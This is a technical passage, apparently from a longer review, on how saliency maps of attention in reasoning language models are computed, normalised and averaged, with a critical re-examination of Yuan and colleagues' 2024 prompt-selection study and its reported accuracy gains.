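Yuan and colleagues found that question-to-prompt flow peaked in shallow layers and that prompt-to-rationale flow rose slightly with depth in successful runs. If they used the answer token as the target, the fall after the peak was partly inevitable. The rise may have been partly inevitable too if their rationale span included the answer, because the span would then contain the only row that can have a nonzero score in the last layer. The architecture doesn't determine the height of the peak or the gap between good and bad runs at a given depth. A useful control would be to replace the prompt with an irrelevant sentence, such as "It's a beautiful day.", one of the nine prompts they tried. If its curve falls in the same way, the fall is not evidence of anything specific to instructions to reason.

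### Confidence multiplies every score

The gradient of the cross-entropy starts at the logits, the raw scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities. For the target token, it equals $p-1$, where $p$ is that token's probability, and for every other token $k$ it equals $p_k$. By the chain rule, the gradient for an attention weight $a$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;=\; -(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial a}-\sum_{k\neq y} w_k\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a}\right),\qquad w_k=\frac{p_k}{1-p},$$

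where $z_y$ is the logit of the target token and the $w_k$ add up to 1. The bracket measures how strongly the weight favours the target over its competitors. The factor in front is the probability that the model gave to all other tokens. It is the same for every weight in the model, so it multiplies the whole map.

At a probability of 0.6 the factor is 0.4, and at 0.99 it is 0.01, so the scores of two runs with the same bracket for every weight would differ 40-fold. Such differences are likely at the answer step, where the rationale has usually just stated the result and the model only has to repeat it. Even the difference between 0.999 and 0.9999, which hardly matters to a user, changes every score tenfold. Averages over runs are also distorted. In a group of 50 runs with equal flow, a single run at 0.6 would contribute almost as much to the mean as the other 49 at 0.99 combined.

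By comparison, the differences that Yuan and colleagues rely on are small. They separated good runs from bad ones for LLaMA-3-8B on GSM8K using a threshold of 5.5 millionths, after trying values between 4 and 7 millionths. A modest change in confidence could easily move a run across that threshold.

The confidence effect probably made their main finding look weaker, though. Models tend to be more confident when they are right, which would lower the scores of good runs. The good runs still scored higher, so if the target was the answer token, the real difference in flow could be larger than they reported. The paper does not give the answer probabilities needed to check this.

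### The model's answer or the correct answer

When the model answers incorrectly, the researcher must also choose whether to compute the loss on the model's answer or the correct one. Suppose the model answers "2" to the pencil problem, giving "2" a probability of 0.95 and the correct answer, "7", a probability of 0.01. The loss on "2" shows which connections influenced the model's answer, while the loss on "7" shows which influenced the probability of the correct answer. The starting signal is one minus the target's probability, so it is 0.05 for "2" and 0.99 for "7". When the model answers correctly, both targets are the same token.

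Using the correct answer as the target for every run therefore inflates the scores of bad runs. A good run with a probability of 0.95 for "7" starts with a signal of 0.05, about a twentieth of that in the bad run, even if attention works equally well in both. The model's own answer is the safer target for comparing the groups, and sometimes the only one available. Yuan and colleagues used the scores to choose among prompts for new questions, so they could not have used the correct answer, which they were trying to find.

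The most direct way to remove the confidence factor is to take the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the loss. This is the same as dividing every score by $1-p$, and it also reduces the error from curvature. In the earlier example of a confident model, the score based on the loss was more than 40 times too small. The score based on the log-odds is 6, which is exactly how much the log-odds would fall without the weight. The program should calculate $1-p$ from the logits in 32-bit precision, because bfloat16, a common two-byte format, rounds a probability of 0.999 to 1, which makes $1-p$ zero.

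A logit difference similarly compares the target token with a single competitor. In the bad run, the difference between the logits of "2" and "7" shows what made the model rank the wrong number above the right one. Its gradient with respect to those logits is +1 and −1, regardless of the model's confidence. A good run has no obvious wrong number to compare with, so the researcher needs one rule for choosing the competitor in both groups, such as taking the second most probable token.

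A third option is to divide all the scores of a run by the length of the gradient vector at the answer position after the last layer. This removes the confidence factor, but it also removes differences in how easily the output matrix separates the candidates. Xu and colleagues instead divide each row by its own total, which cancels the confidence factor because it is the same along the row. However, a row with almost no effect on the loss then counts as much as an important one. They also add $10^{-8}$ to each total to avoid dividing by zero. This has little effect unless the scores are tiny, but a row whose scores add up to $10^{-8}$ would come out at half its proper size.

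### Storing the matrices

Most software no longer stores attention matrices. Fused kernels, such as FlashAttention, compute a head's output in small pieces and discard the weights as they go. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, part of the Transformers library documentation, explains that basic attention, called "eager", builds the full matrix in memory, while optimized versions rearrange the calculation to reduce memory traffic. Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes how to switch versions without reloading the model, so a researcher can generate with a fast kernel and use the eager version only for the gradient run. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* specifies that, with the right option set, the library returns one array per layer containing the weights after the softmax. The two versions round differently, so it is worth checking that the eager run predicts the same answer.

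Memory grows with the square of the text's length. For a model with 40 layers of 40 heads, the matrices hold

$$40 \times 40 \times 1{,}000^2 = 1.6 \text{ billion}$$

weights at 1,000 tokens, or 3.2 GB at two bytes each. At 16,000 tokens, they take up about 820 GB, and keeping all the gradients doubles this. An H200, a recent data-centre GPU, has 141 GB of memory and the newer B300 has 288 GB, according to NVIDIA figures reproduced in *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026). Texts of this length are normal for current reasoning models. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b writes more than 20,000 reasoning tokens on average for each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition.

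The researcher does not need to hold all the attention matrices in memory at once. The gradient for an attention weight depends only on a value vector and the gradient at the head's output, and both are available after a run with a fused kernel. The researcher can save these with the queries and keys, then recompute one block of attention weights at a time, add up its scores and discard it. At 16,000 tokens, a single head's matrix takes about 0.5 GB, and smaller blocks take less.

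Computation is easier still if each row has its own loss, because attention at position $t$ cannot change anything at earlier positions. The program can therefore treat the stored keys and values from those positions as constants and backpropagate through position $t$ alone. For gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers of 64 heads, one row at 20,000 tokens takes about 61 MB across all heads. Xu and colleagues generated up to 32,768 tokens on a single GPU. Their appendix describes row-by-row backpropagation but not how they managed memory.

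### Layers with windows and layers without weights

In some models, part of the map is empty because of the architecture. The two GPT-OSS models alternate between dense layers and layers with a sliding window of 128 tokens, which set the score of any more distant token to zero. The pencil problem fits inside the window, but a long rationale does not. If 20,000 reasoning tokens follow a question of 100 tokens, only about 0.4% of the question-to-rationale cells in a windowed layer can be nonzero. A layer curve for this flow would zigzag between dense and windowed layers, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the layers had learned different roles.

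*Graphical einops* (2026) lists 18 of 36 layers as windowed in the larger GPT-OSS model and 50 of 60 in Google's Gemma 4 31B, whose window is 1,024 tokens. Plotting windowed and non-windowed layers separately makes sense. Xu and colleagues compared the bottom and top quarters of the layers in gpt-oss-20b, one of the models they studied. Each quarter has six layers, three of them windowed, so the windows cannot explain a difference between shallow and deep layers, but they do reduce long-distance flow in both.

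GPT-OSS also has a learned term in the denominator of each head's softmax. This allows a head to give little or no attention to any token, so the weights in a row can add up to less than 1. The earlier objection about adding a constant to every value vector therefore does not apply to this model, because the resulting change in output depends on the row's total and no fixed bias can cancel it. Setting a weight to zero is also less artificial, because the model itself can produce rows that add up to less than 1.

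Hybrid models need different treatment. MiniMax-Text-01, described in Hugging Face's *MiniMax*, uses Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention that can carry earlier text forward as a running summary. Such a layer can move information over any distance, but it has no softmax weights whose gradients the method could use. A layer curve should therefore leave the layer blank instead of showing zero, which in a windowed layer means that no information passed directly between two positions.

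## Averaging over heads, layers and spans

In a model with 40 layers of 40 heads, the pencil problem produces 1,656,000 saliency scores. The usual plot reduces these, through sums and averages, to three curves of 40 points each. Published studies compute the sums and averages differently, and some of the differences change the shape of the curves.

### From cells to curves

Let $s^{(\ell,h)}_{i,j}$ be the saliency score in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, where $i$ is the query position and $j$ the key position. If $Q$, $P$ and $R$ are the sets of positions in the question, prompt and rationale, each flow has a pair set, which lists the cells that belong to it:

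$$C_{qp}=\{(i,j): i\in P,\, j\in Q\},\quad C_{qr}=\{(i,j): i\in R,\, j\in Q\},\quad C_{pr}=\{(i,j): i\in R,\, j\in P\}.$$

The span flow in one head is the mean score over the pair set, and the layer curve is the mean of the span flow over the $H$ heads of each layer. For question to prompt, these are

$$F^{(\ell,h)}_{qp}=\frac{1}{|C_{qp}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in C_{qp}} s^{(\ell,h)}_{i,j},\qquad F^{(\ell)}_{qp}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}F^{(\ell,h)}_{qp}.$$

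The other two flows use the same formulas with their own pair sets. Yuan and colleagues also average the whole matrices over all $L$ layers and all heads to get a single map,

$$\bar s_{i,j}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}s^{(\ell,h)}_{i,j},$$

which keeps every pair of tokens but loses the depth.

In the pencil problem, the three pair sets cover 489 of the 1,035 cells that the causal mask permits. The other 546 either connect tokens within the same span or lie in the five rows of the answer. When the loss is on the answer token, only row 43, which is one of those five, can have a nonzero saliency score in the last layer. All three curves therefore end at zero unless the researcher counts the answer as part of the rationale or gives it its own span.

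### Six tokens, two layers, two heads

Suppose a text has two question tokens (positions 1 and 2), two prompt tokens (3 and 4) and two rationale tokens (5 and 6). The model predicts the answer from position 6, and the loss is on that answer. The table gives the signed product of weight and gradient for each cell, in thousandths. A semicolon separates the two rows of each block.

| Layer and head | Question to prompt (rows 3; 4) | Question to rationale (rows 5; 6) | Prompt to rationale (rows 5; 6) |
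|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head A | +8, −4; +6, +2 | +2, −1; +3, +2 | +1, −1; +1, +1 |
| Layer 1, head B | −4, +2; −4, −2 | −1, +1; −1, +1 | +2, +1; +3, −2 |
| Layer 2, head A | 0, 0; 0, 0 | 0, 0; +3, −1 | 0, 0; +7, +5 |
| Layer 2, head B | 0, 0; 0, 0 | 0, 0; +6, −2 | 0, 0; −3, +1 |

In layer 1, the question-to-prompt flow is (8 + 4 + 6 + 2)/4 = 5 for head A and (4 + 2 + 4 + 2)/4 = 3 for head B. The first point on the question-to-prompt curve is their mean, 4. The same calculation gives the other points.

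| Flow (thousandths) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Mean of both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to prompt | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Question to rationale | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Prompt to rationale | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 |

The averages over both layers are nearly equal, although the question-to-prompt flow occurs entirely in layer 1. The main drawback of a single map is that it hides this difference between layers.

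The prompt-to-rationale flow in layer 2 is also lower than it looks in the table of products, because the mean includes row 5, which is always zero in the last layer. With row 6 alone, the flow would be 4 instead of 2. In a rationale of 200 tokens, a single nonzero row would make up only 1/200 of the block.

### Which index comes first

Attention code stores the query position first, so row $i$, column $j$ describes flow from token $j$ to token $i$. Many papers follow this order, including Wang and colleagues' paper and *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which defines $(i,j)$ as the proportion of information that token $i$ retrieves from token $j$. Yuan and colleagues use the opposite order. They describe $(i,j)$ as flow from token $i$ to token $j$, and their question-to-prompt pair set has $i$ in the question and $j$ in the prompt. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which deals with models that reason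 about images, also puts the source first.

If a program applies Yuan and colleagues' pair set literally to a stored attention matrix, it selects the cells in rows 1 and 2 and columns 3 and 4 of the six-token example. These cells hold the attention from question tokens to prompt tokens that come after them, so the causal mask sets them all to zero in every head and layer.

An all-zero curve is easy to notice, but the mistake is harder to spot if some inputs have the instruction before the question. In those inputs, the same rows and columns hold the flow from the prompt to the question, so the program plots nonzero values under the wrong label.

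The index order can even change within one paper. Fan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption*, study soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed in front of the question instead of words. Their formulas for flow between spans put the source first, but their formula for the total influence of one soft token puts the reading position first. They still describe the latter as flow from the first index to the second, which, taken literally, would send information backwards from the rationale to the soft prompt.

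*METER* contains a different error. Its pair sets put the reading token first, but its printed score multiplies the gradient by the transposed attention matrix. Computed element by element, this product would be zero at every cell in those pair sets. The published scores aren't zero, so the code presumably doesn't transpose the matrix.

The program can catch most of these errors by checking that every row number in a pair set is larger than every column number, and that no block sums to exactly zero in the first layer.

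### Absolute value before or after the heads

Suppose two heads have signed products of +0.04 and −0.03 for the same pair of tokens. Taking absolute values before adding gives 0.07, which measures the total size of the heads' individual effects at this connection, regardless of sign. Adding first and then taking the absolute value gives 0.01, which estimates the size of the change in loss if the connection were removed from all the heads at once.

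The choice can change the shape of a curve. In the six-token example, adding the heads first and then dividing by two gives these flows:

| Flow (thousandths) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question to prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Question to rationale | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Prompt to rationale | 1 | 1.25 |

The question-to-prompt flow no longer dominates layer 1, and the question-to-rationale curve, which was flat, now doubles with depth. The model is the same, but the results change because the heads' saliency values for the question mostly conflict in layer 1 and agree in layer 2.

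Cancellation increases with the number of heads. If 40 heads had products of equal size and random sign, adding them before taking the absolute value would give about an eighth of the sum of their absolute values. Real heads aren't random, but this example shows how much the two versions can differ in a large model.

Both versions are in current use. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which studies worked examples that mislead a model, adds the heads first. So does *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tunes language models to rate the danger in descriptions of scenes. The table compares their formulas with those of the other studies.

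| Study | Absolute value | Order of indices | What the study averages or reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | After adding heads | Reader first | Mean over pairs, plotted as relative sizes |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2024 | Before | Source first | Mean over pairs and heads |
| Yan and colleagues, 2025 | After adding heads | Reader first | Scores of single tokens, with one map for each output step |
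| Fan and colleagues, 2025 | After adding heads | Both | Mean over pairs |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | Before | Reader first | Mean over heads, then shares of each row, then mean over pairs |
| *METER*, 2026 | Before | Reader first | Described as means, but the values are shares |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | After adding heads | Reader first | Mean over pairs, reported as percentages of each layer |
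| *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, 2026 | Before | Reader first | Mean over layers, heads and answer positions, rescaled for each example |

Chen Shen worked on the 2024 study and both 2025 studies, which use different versions, so the split isn't between research groups. The heights of the studies' curves measure different quantities and aren't directly comparable.

Wang and colleagues mention the alternative in a footnote and report, without figures, that it gives "quite similar results". That is some reassurance for the flow through label words in text classification, which they studied, but weak evidence for comparisons of good and bad reasoning. If the heads' scores agree in sign more in good runs than in bad ones, adding them before taking absolute values would show a gap between the groups even if the absolute scores were the same.

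Xu and colleagues take absolute values before adding because positive and negative scores could otherwise cancel within a step of the reasoning. This is the better choice for mapping activity. Adding the signed products first is better for predicting the result of attention blocking, because an experiment that cuts a connection usually cuts it in every head. A prediction for blocking a whole span should likewise add the signed products over all heads and all cells in the span. Computing both versions takes no extra backward pass, so a study can report both.

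Whether scores are added or averaged over heads matters less. Wang and colleagues write that they average the heads, but their formula adds them. Within one model, this changes only the scale of the plot. But if one model has 32 heads per layer and another has 64, adding makes the second model's scores twice as large even if its typical head is no more active.

### Means depend on length

A mean over pairs allows comparisons between spans of different lengths, but it still depends on length. Suppose the scores between a 50-token question and the rationale add up to 0.001 in one head. With a 40-token rationale, the block has 2,000 pairs and the mean is $5\times10^{-7}$. With a 200-token rationale, the block has 10,000 pairs and the mean is $1\times10^{-7}$. The total is the same, but the second run appears to have a fifth of the flow.

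A constant total is plausible when the loss is on the answer token. The answer may depend on a few numbers in the rationale, so extra sentences add many cells with scores near zero. If every row has its own loss, each new row adds its own scores, so the total tends to grow with the rationale and the mean changes less.

This matters when comparing good and bad runs because wrong answers may come with longer text. Of the 180 wrong answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Yan and colleagues sorted, 65 involved repeated output. Repetition after the answer has no effect if the program stops at the answer step, but repetition before it makes the rationale longer and lowers the mean. Length can also change whether a run passes a fixed threshold. A run with a flow of 8 millionths would pass Yuan and colleagues' threshold of 5.5 millionths, but the same total spread over a rationale twice as long would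 give 4 millionths and fail.

Reporting the sum instead creates the opposite bias, because longer spans have more cells that add to the total. A useful compromise is to sum the scores over the key positions and average over the query positions, which gives the average amount that a rationale token receives from the whole question. Adding filler to the question doesn't lower this value, although adding filler to the rationale still does. The most convincing way to check whether length explains a gap between good and bad runs is to compare runs with rationales of similar length and see if the gap disappears.

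The length of the prompt has the same effect. "Let's think step by step." has six tokens in the pencil example. If a 30-token instruction had the same total score from the question, its mean question-to-prompt flow would be a fifth as large. Ranking prompts by mean flow may therefore favour short ones.

### Dividing by a row or a layer

Xu and colleagues average over the heads, scale each row so that its entries add up to 1 (row normalisation), and then average over spans.

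In layer 2 of the six-token example, row 6 has head averages of 4.5 and 1.5 for the two question tokens and 5 and 3 for the two prompt tokens. If its scores for the rationale tokens are 4 and 2, the row adds up to 20, and the shares are 30% for the question, 40% for the prompt and 30% for the rationale. Multiplying the row by any constant leaves these shares unchanged, so normalisation removes real differences in strength along with the effect of the model's confidence.

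The shares also depend on whether the program averages the heads before or after normalising them. Suppose one head's scores in a row add up to 0.02 and another's to 0.0002. If the program averages before normalising, the first head almost completely determines the shares, but if it normalises each head before averaging, both heads count equally.

Row shares don't remove the effect of length either. If every permitted cell in a row had the same score, each would have a share of $1/t$ at position $t$, which is 0.5% at position 200 and 0.005% at position 20,000. The mean share in a block therefore tends to fall as the reasoning gets longer, even if the model treats early and late steps the same way. Multiplying each share by $t$ corrects for this, so that a value of 1 always means an average connection.

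Xu and colleagues' measure of flow within a step needs a further correction. Their formula divides by the full number of cells in the step's square block, but the mask forces nearly half of them to zero. For a 50-token step, only 1,275 of the 2,500 cells can be nonzero. The formula therefore understates flow within a step by about half compared with flow between steps. This affects correct and wrong runs similarly, so it matters most when comparing blocks within one map.

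Other studies divide each flow by the layer's total. *METER* calls its values mean scores, but the five flows in each column of its results add up to 1, so they must be shares. Jiang and colleagues also report percentages. Shares can mislead because a flow's share falls when another flow grows, even if the first flow hasn't changed. If three flows are 2, 1 and 1, the first has a share of 50%. If the third grows to 5 and the others stay the same, the first flow's share drops to 25%. A lower share for evidence in wrong answers could therefore mean that the model used the evidence less or used something else more.

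Layer shares also exaggerate the effect of the target loss. In one of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, only one of the four flows ends at the position that predicts the final rating, and its share approaches 100% in the deepest layers. When the loss is computed on that rating, the other three flows are zero in the last layer, so this flow's share must be exactly 100% there. Its absolute size could be falling even as its share rises.

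### First tokens and template tokens

Many heads give a large part of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. This token, called an attention sink, can outweigh everything else in a raw attention map, so Yan and colleagues set its attention to zero in their plots.

They then found that raw attention and saliency looked very similar in their examples, and concluded that attention can serve as an approximate substitute for saliency. But they had removed the first token, one of the places where the two were most likely to differ, so their finding covers only the remaining tokens in the cases they plotted.

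A sink can also distort saliency maps, because the arbitrary constant in a head's value vectors affects saliency most where the attention weight is largest. Subtracting the row's mean gradient removes the constant's effect.

Whether the sink affects a span flow depends on where the span begins. Some tokenizers put a special marker at the start of every text, so the sink lies outside the question. If there is no marker or prefix such as "Q:", the sink is the first word of the question, which would be "Mia" in the pencil problem. Suppose "Mia" has an average score of 0.020 in the question-to-prompt block and the other 18 question tokens average 0.001. The block's mean is then 0.002 with "Mia" and 0.001 without it, so one column accounts for about half of the flow. Wang and colleagues' pair set for the flow into a label word includes every earlier token, so it always includes the first one.

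Chat models add further tokens that belong to none of the three spans. If the instruction ends the user's message, markers that close this message and open the model's reply come between the prompt and the rationale. The model then predicts the first word of the rationale from the last marker rather than from the last word of the instruction. These markers can attend to the whole question and prompt, and the rationale can attend to the markers. A map with three spans will miss any information that takes this route.

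Adding the chat-template markers to the prompt span would hide the difference between the instruction and the chat format. It is better to treat the markers as a fourth span and plot their flows too. If those flows are strong, running the model with the same template but no instruction would show how much of the flow is due to the instruction.

### Strong heads and strong tokens

An average over heads can't distinguish a few specialised heads from many weak ones. If one head in a layer has a flow of 0.041 and the other 39 have 0.001 each, the mean is 0.002. A layer in which all 40 heads have a flow of 0.002 has the same mean. Cutting the strongest head might stop most of the flow in the first layer, but cutting any one head might hardly affect the second.

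The simplest remedy is to plot the largest single-head value next to the mean. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a benchmark for matching idioms across languages, goes further, though it uses raw attention instead of saliency. It keeps the ten highest-scoring heads for each sample, then selects the 50 heads that appear most often across samples. This shows whether the same heads are active from sample to sample, which a layer curve can't show.

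Selecting heads because they differ between good and bad runs can produce a gap by chance. In a model with 1,600 heads, about 80 would pass a test for a difference at the 5% level even if the two groups didn't differ. A curve based on those 80 would show a clear gap on the runs used to select them. Researchers should therefore select the heads on one set of runs and draw the curves on another.

Averages over pairs hide strong tokens in the same way. A question-to-rationale flow may come almost entirely from the "3" and the "4" in the pencil problem or be spread over all 19 tokens. Fan and colleagues detect single influential tokens by adding up each soft token's scores over all later question and rationale positions. They flag a token if its total is more than ten times the average for the soft prompt. The same column totals would show whether the rationale draws on the numbers in a word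 problem or on its punctuation.

### Prompts that come before the question

Fan and colleagues measure the flow from the prompt to the question, whereas Yuan and colleagues measure the flow from the question to the prompt. Fan and colleagues have to measure from prompt to question because their soft prompt comes first, so its vectors are the same for every question. The soft prompt can affect how the model processes the question, but it can't carry information from the question to the rationale.

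The same is true of an instruction in a system message, which chat formats put before the user's text. Prompt-to-rationale flow exists in both arrangements, but it can include information from the question only when the prompt follows the question. If an instruction appears both before and after the question, its two copies need separate spans.

### What to report

Someone who wants to reproduce a map needs the following details:

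- The exact input and output as token IDs, with the first and last position of every span. This settles where the template tokens, the punctuation and the answer belong.
- The target loss, including whether it uses the model's own answer or the correct one, and the probability of that answer in each run.
- The order of the indices in the stored matrix and in the pair sets.
- Whether the absolute value comes before or after combining the heads, and whether the program adds the heads or averages them.
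- Whether each flow is a mean, a sum or a share. For a mean, the number of cells should exclude masked ones. For a share, the report should give the total as well.
- The lengths of the question, prompt and rationale in each group of runs.
- The treatment of the first token, with the curves both with and without it.
- The layers and heads in each average, any layers with windows or without attention weights, and the runs used to select heads.
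- The number of runs behind each curve and the spread between them. For heat maps, the colour scale also matters. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* normalises colours separately in each panel, so equally dark cells in two panels can have different scores.
- The three span flows for every head, layer and run. In a model with 40 layers of 40 heads, this is 4,800 numbers per run, or about 19 kB at four bytes each. Storing the positive and negative parts separately doubles the size and lets other researchers see how much each average conceals.

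## The 2024 study of good and bad reasoning

Yuan and colleagues posted their study on 30 September 2024 and revised it twice in October. NeurIPS accepted it that year. The study remains the main source for claims about how the question, prompt and rationale interact when reasoning succeeds or fails. It covers Qwen-14B, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and LLaMA-3-8B, open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 that are well behind current ones.

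The instruction to reason has also become somewhat less important since then. In *METER*, a chain-of-thought instruction changed the accuracy of four newer instruction-tuned models by between −3.7 and +5.3 percentage points. It made all four slightly worse on the easiest of the test's three levels, where they had to identify a cause or effect stated in the text. These changes are small compared with the 30-point gain on GSM8K that Kojima and colleagues found, although the tasks differ.

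### Fifty good runs and fifty bad ones

For the main analysis, Yuan and colleagues ran Qwen-14B on GSM8K problems with two prompts and compared 50 good runs with 50 bad ones. The question-to-prompt and prompt-to-rationale flows were higher in the good runs, while the question-to-rationale flow was similar in both groups. The layer curves also had different shapes:

| Flow | Shape of the curve | Good runs compared with bad runs |
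|---|---|---|
| Question to prompt | Peaks in shallow layers | Higher |
| Question to rationale | Low throughout | Similar |
| Prompt to rationale | Rises slowly with depth in good runs | Higher |

The researchers interpreted the curves as a two-stage process in which information about the question's meaning first flows into the prompt, and the rationale then draws on the question both directly and through the prompt. They argued that the reasoning will probably fail if either stage is weak.

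The order of the stages is weak evidence for this account, because the architecture forces part of the early peak and later fall when the loss is on the answer token. The gap between good and bad runs at the same depth is stronger evidence, but other differences between the groups could also produce it. For example, unless both groups contain the same questions, the good runs will tend to have easier ones. Easier problems are often shorter, which raises the mean flow even if the model processes both groups in the same way.

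Yuan and colleagues also drew heatmaps with a cell for each head in each layer. These show differences between heads that the layer curves average out. But Qwen-14B has 1,600 heads, so a difference in a single cell is good evidence only if it appears again in new runs.

The 2024 study repeated the analysis on LLaMA-2 to check that the pattern wasn't peculiar to Qwen. A second model is useful, but it doesn't rule out question difficulty, answer confidence or rationale length as explanations. If good runs have easier questions in one model, they probably do in the other too, so both models could show the same misleading gap.

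### The question-to-rationale flow

According to the paper's abstract, the question-to-prompt and question-to-rationale flows jointly influence the result most. This is hard to reconcile with the layer curves, where the question-to-rationale flow is low and looks similar in good and bad runs. Judging by the curves, the prompt-to-rationale flow should be the second most informative.

One way to make sense of the claim is that the flow is necessary but doesn't vary much. A model needs the 3, the 4 and the 5 to solve the pencil problem, so the rationale may draw on the question to a similar extent whether the reasoning goes right or wrong. The flow would then be important for solving the problem but useless for telling good runs from bad ones. Comparing good and bad runs can't show that the flow is necessary. That would take an experiment that removes it.

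Alternatively, the curve may be low because the mean divides by so many pairs of tokens. With a 50-token question, a 6-token prompt and a 150-token rationale, there are 300 question-to-prompt pairs and 7,500 question-to-rationale pairs. If the mean question-to-rationale score is a fifth of the mean question-to-prompt score, its total is still five times as large. A low curve therefore doesn't show that the direct route is weak. But the averaging doesn't explain why the good and bad curves are similar, so it doesn't support the claim that this flow separates the two groups.

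The claim that reasoning fails if either stage is weak also needs a different test. Higher average flows in the good runs don't show that both stages have to be strong in the same run. A direct test would divide the runs into four groups by whether the question-to-prompt flow and the flow into the rationale are each high or low. If both stages have to be strong, accuracy should be clearly higher in the group where both flows are high than in the other three. If each stage only adds to the chance of success, accuracy in the two mixed groups should fall between the high-high and low-low groups.

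### Choosing among finished runs

Yuan and colleagues built a prompt-selection method on these results, which they call instance-adaptive prompting. It starts from nine candidate prompts and combines the three flows of each run into a weighted score,

$$S=\lambda_1F_{qp}+\lambda_2F_{qr}+\lambda_3F_{pr},$$

where the $\lambda$s are fixed weights and each $F$ is one number for the whole run. A higher score is supposed to indicate better reasoning.

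They tried two ways of using the score. In sequential substitution, the program tries the prompts one at a time and accepts the first run whose score passes a threshold. In majority voting, it runs all nine prompts, keeps the three runs with the highest scores and returns their most common answer.

Suppose the pencil problem is scored with equal weights and a threshold of 5.5, in millionths. If the three flows under "Let's think step by step." are 9, 3 and 4 and the model correctly answers 7, the score is 5.3, so sequential substitution rejects the run. If the flows under the next prompt are 10, 3 and 5 and the model answers 2, the score is 6, so the program accepts the wrong answer.

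As this example shows, the program can compute the score only after the model has written an answer. The method therefore ranks finished runs rather than predicting which prompt will suit a question, which makes its name slightly misleading. It also has to beat gradient-free ways of choosing among several answers, such as a simple vote, the probability the model gave each answer, or even length.

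Both methods also take more compute than a fixed prompt. The majority vote needs nine generations and nine gradient runs for each question. Sequential substitution can stop after one of each, but it can also go through the whole list.

Adding up the flows doesn't fit the two-stage account very well either. With equal weights, a run with flows of 18, 0 and 0 gets the same score as one with flows of 6, 6 and 6. The first run should do badly if success requires the question to reach both the prompt and the rationale. The smallest flow, after scaling all three to comparable sizes, would fit the account better than their sum.

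### The accuracy gain on GSM8K

With LLaMA-3-8B, the majority vote reached 66.34% accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions (875 correct), compared with 64.52% (851 correct) for the best fixed prompt.

Yuan and colleagues give no error bars. Greedy decoding produces the same answers each time, but the result still depends on which questions are in the test set. If two separate sets of 1,319 questions had given these accuracies, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1.8 to +5.4 points. Since both methods answered the same questions, a paired test is more precise, but it requires the number of questions that only one method answered correctly. A net gain of 24 questions would be significant at the 5% level only if there were fewer than about 150 such questions (11% of the test), and different prompts could easily produce more.

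However, the baseline puts the method at a disadvantage. Yuan and colleagues compared it with the prompt that scored highest on the test itself, which a user could not have identified beforehand. That prompt's lead over the other eight is probably partly luck, so its accuracy on new questions would tend to be a little lower.

Even if the gain is real, it may come from the vote and not from the saliency scores. If a model is right 60% of the time under each of three prompts and its errors are independent, at least two of the three answers will be right 64.8% of the time. A majority vote would therefore gain nearly five points without any information about which run is better. Errors under different prompts usually overlap, which reduces the gain from voting, but the gain here is less than two points.

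Comparing the vote over the three highest-scoring runs with votes over three random runs and over all nine would show how much the scores contribute. A fixed set of three good prompts would be another useful comparison, because the nine candidates include the irrelevant "It's a beautiful day." and a method could improve the vote just by avoiding the weakest prompts. That would be useful in practice, but it wouldn't require adapting the prompt to each question.

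### The appendix

The appendix includes a test without the vote, in which the program simply returns the answer from the run with the highest score. This is the most direct published test of the ranking. On three datasets, it did worse than the best fixed prompt:

| Dataset | Questions | Best fixed prompt | Highest-scoring run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 570 | 56.67% | 52.98% | −21 questions |
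| Causal Judgement | 187 | 16.04% | 15.51% | −1 question |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 250 | 40.00% | 36.80% | −8 questions |

The question counts are inferred from the published percentages. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects, and the full version has about 14,000 questions, so Yuan and colleagues seem to have used a sample. In Tracking Shuffled Objects, the model has to follow a series of swaps and say who ends up with what.

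A perfect ranking of the nine runs would be at least as accurate as the best fixed prompt, because a correct run would be ranked first whenever that prompt gives the right answer. Choosing runs by saliency score was less accurate than that prompt on these datasets, so the score is well short of perfect.

Choosing a run by its score could still be better than chance. Picking a run at random would give the average accuracy of the nine prompts, which is lower than the accuracy of the best one. The differences in the table are also small for the number of questions. If nine equally good prompts made independent errors on 250 questions, the best would score about 4.6 points above its true accuracy by luck, which is more than the 3.2-point shortfall on Tracking Shuffled Objects. A comparison with the average prompt would show whether the score contains useful information. But the ranking alone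 clearly doesn't match the majority vote, so much of the benefit probably comes from voting.

The Causal Judgement results have a more basic problem. The questions ask for yes or no, so guessing would give about 50%, but the best fixed prompt got 16%. The program probably didn't recognise many of the answers. If so, accuracy on this dataset mainly measures how often the output matched a text pattern, and is weak evidence of how well the model reasons. The saliency scores would be affected too, because the program needs to find the answer before it can compute them at the right position.

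Sequential substitution is sensitive to its threshold. On GSM8K, thresholds between 4 and 7 millionths gave accuracies from 59.82% to 65.36%, a difference of 73 correct answers. The best threshold gave only 11 more correct answers than the best fixed prompt, and the worst gave 62 fewer. A user with a new model or a new type of question would have to find a good threshold first, because the score depends on the model's confidence and the length of the text as well as on the reasoning.

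The test scores for the best threshold in the appendix and for voting over three runs are the same as those in the main results. This suggests that Yuan and colleagues chose these settings by test accuracy. If so, the reported gains are somewhat too high. They could have chosen the settings on GSM8K's training set of about 7,500 problems and used the test set only once.

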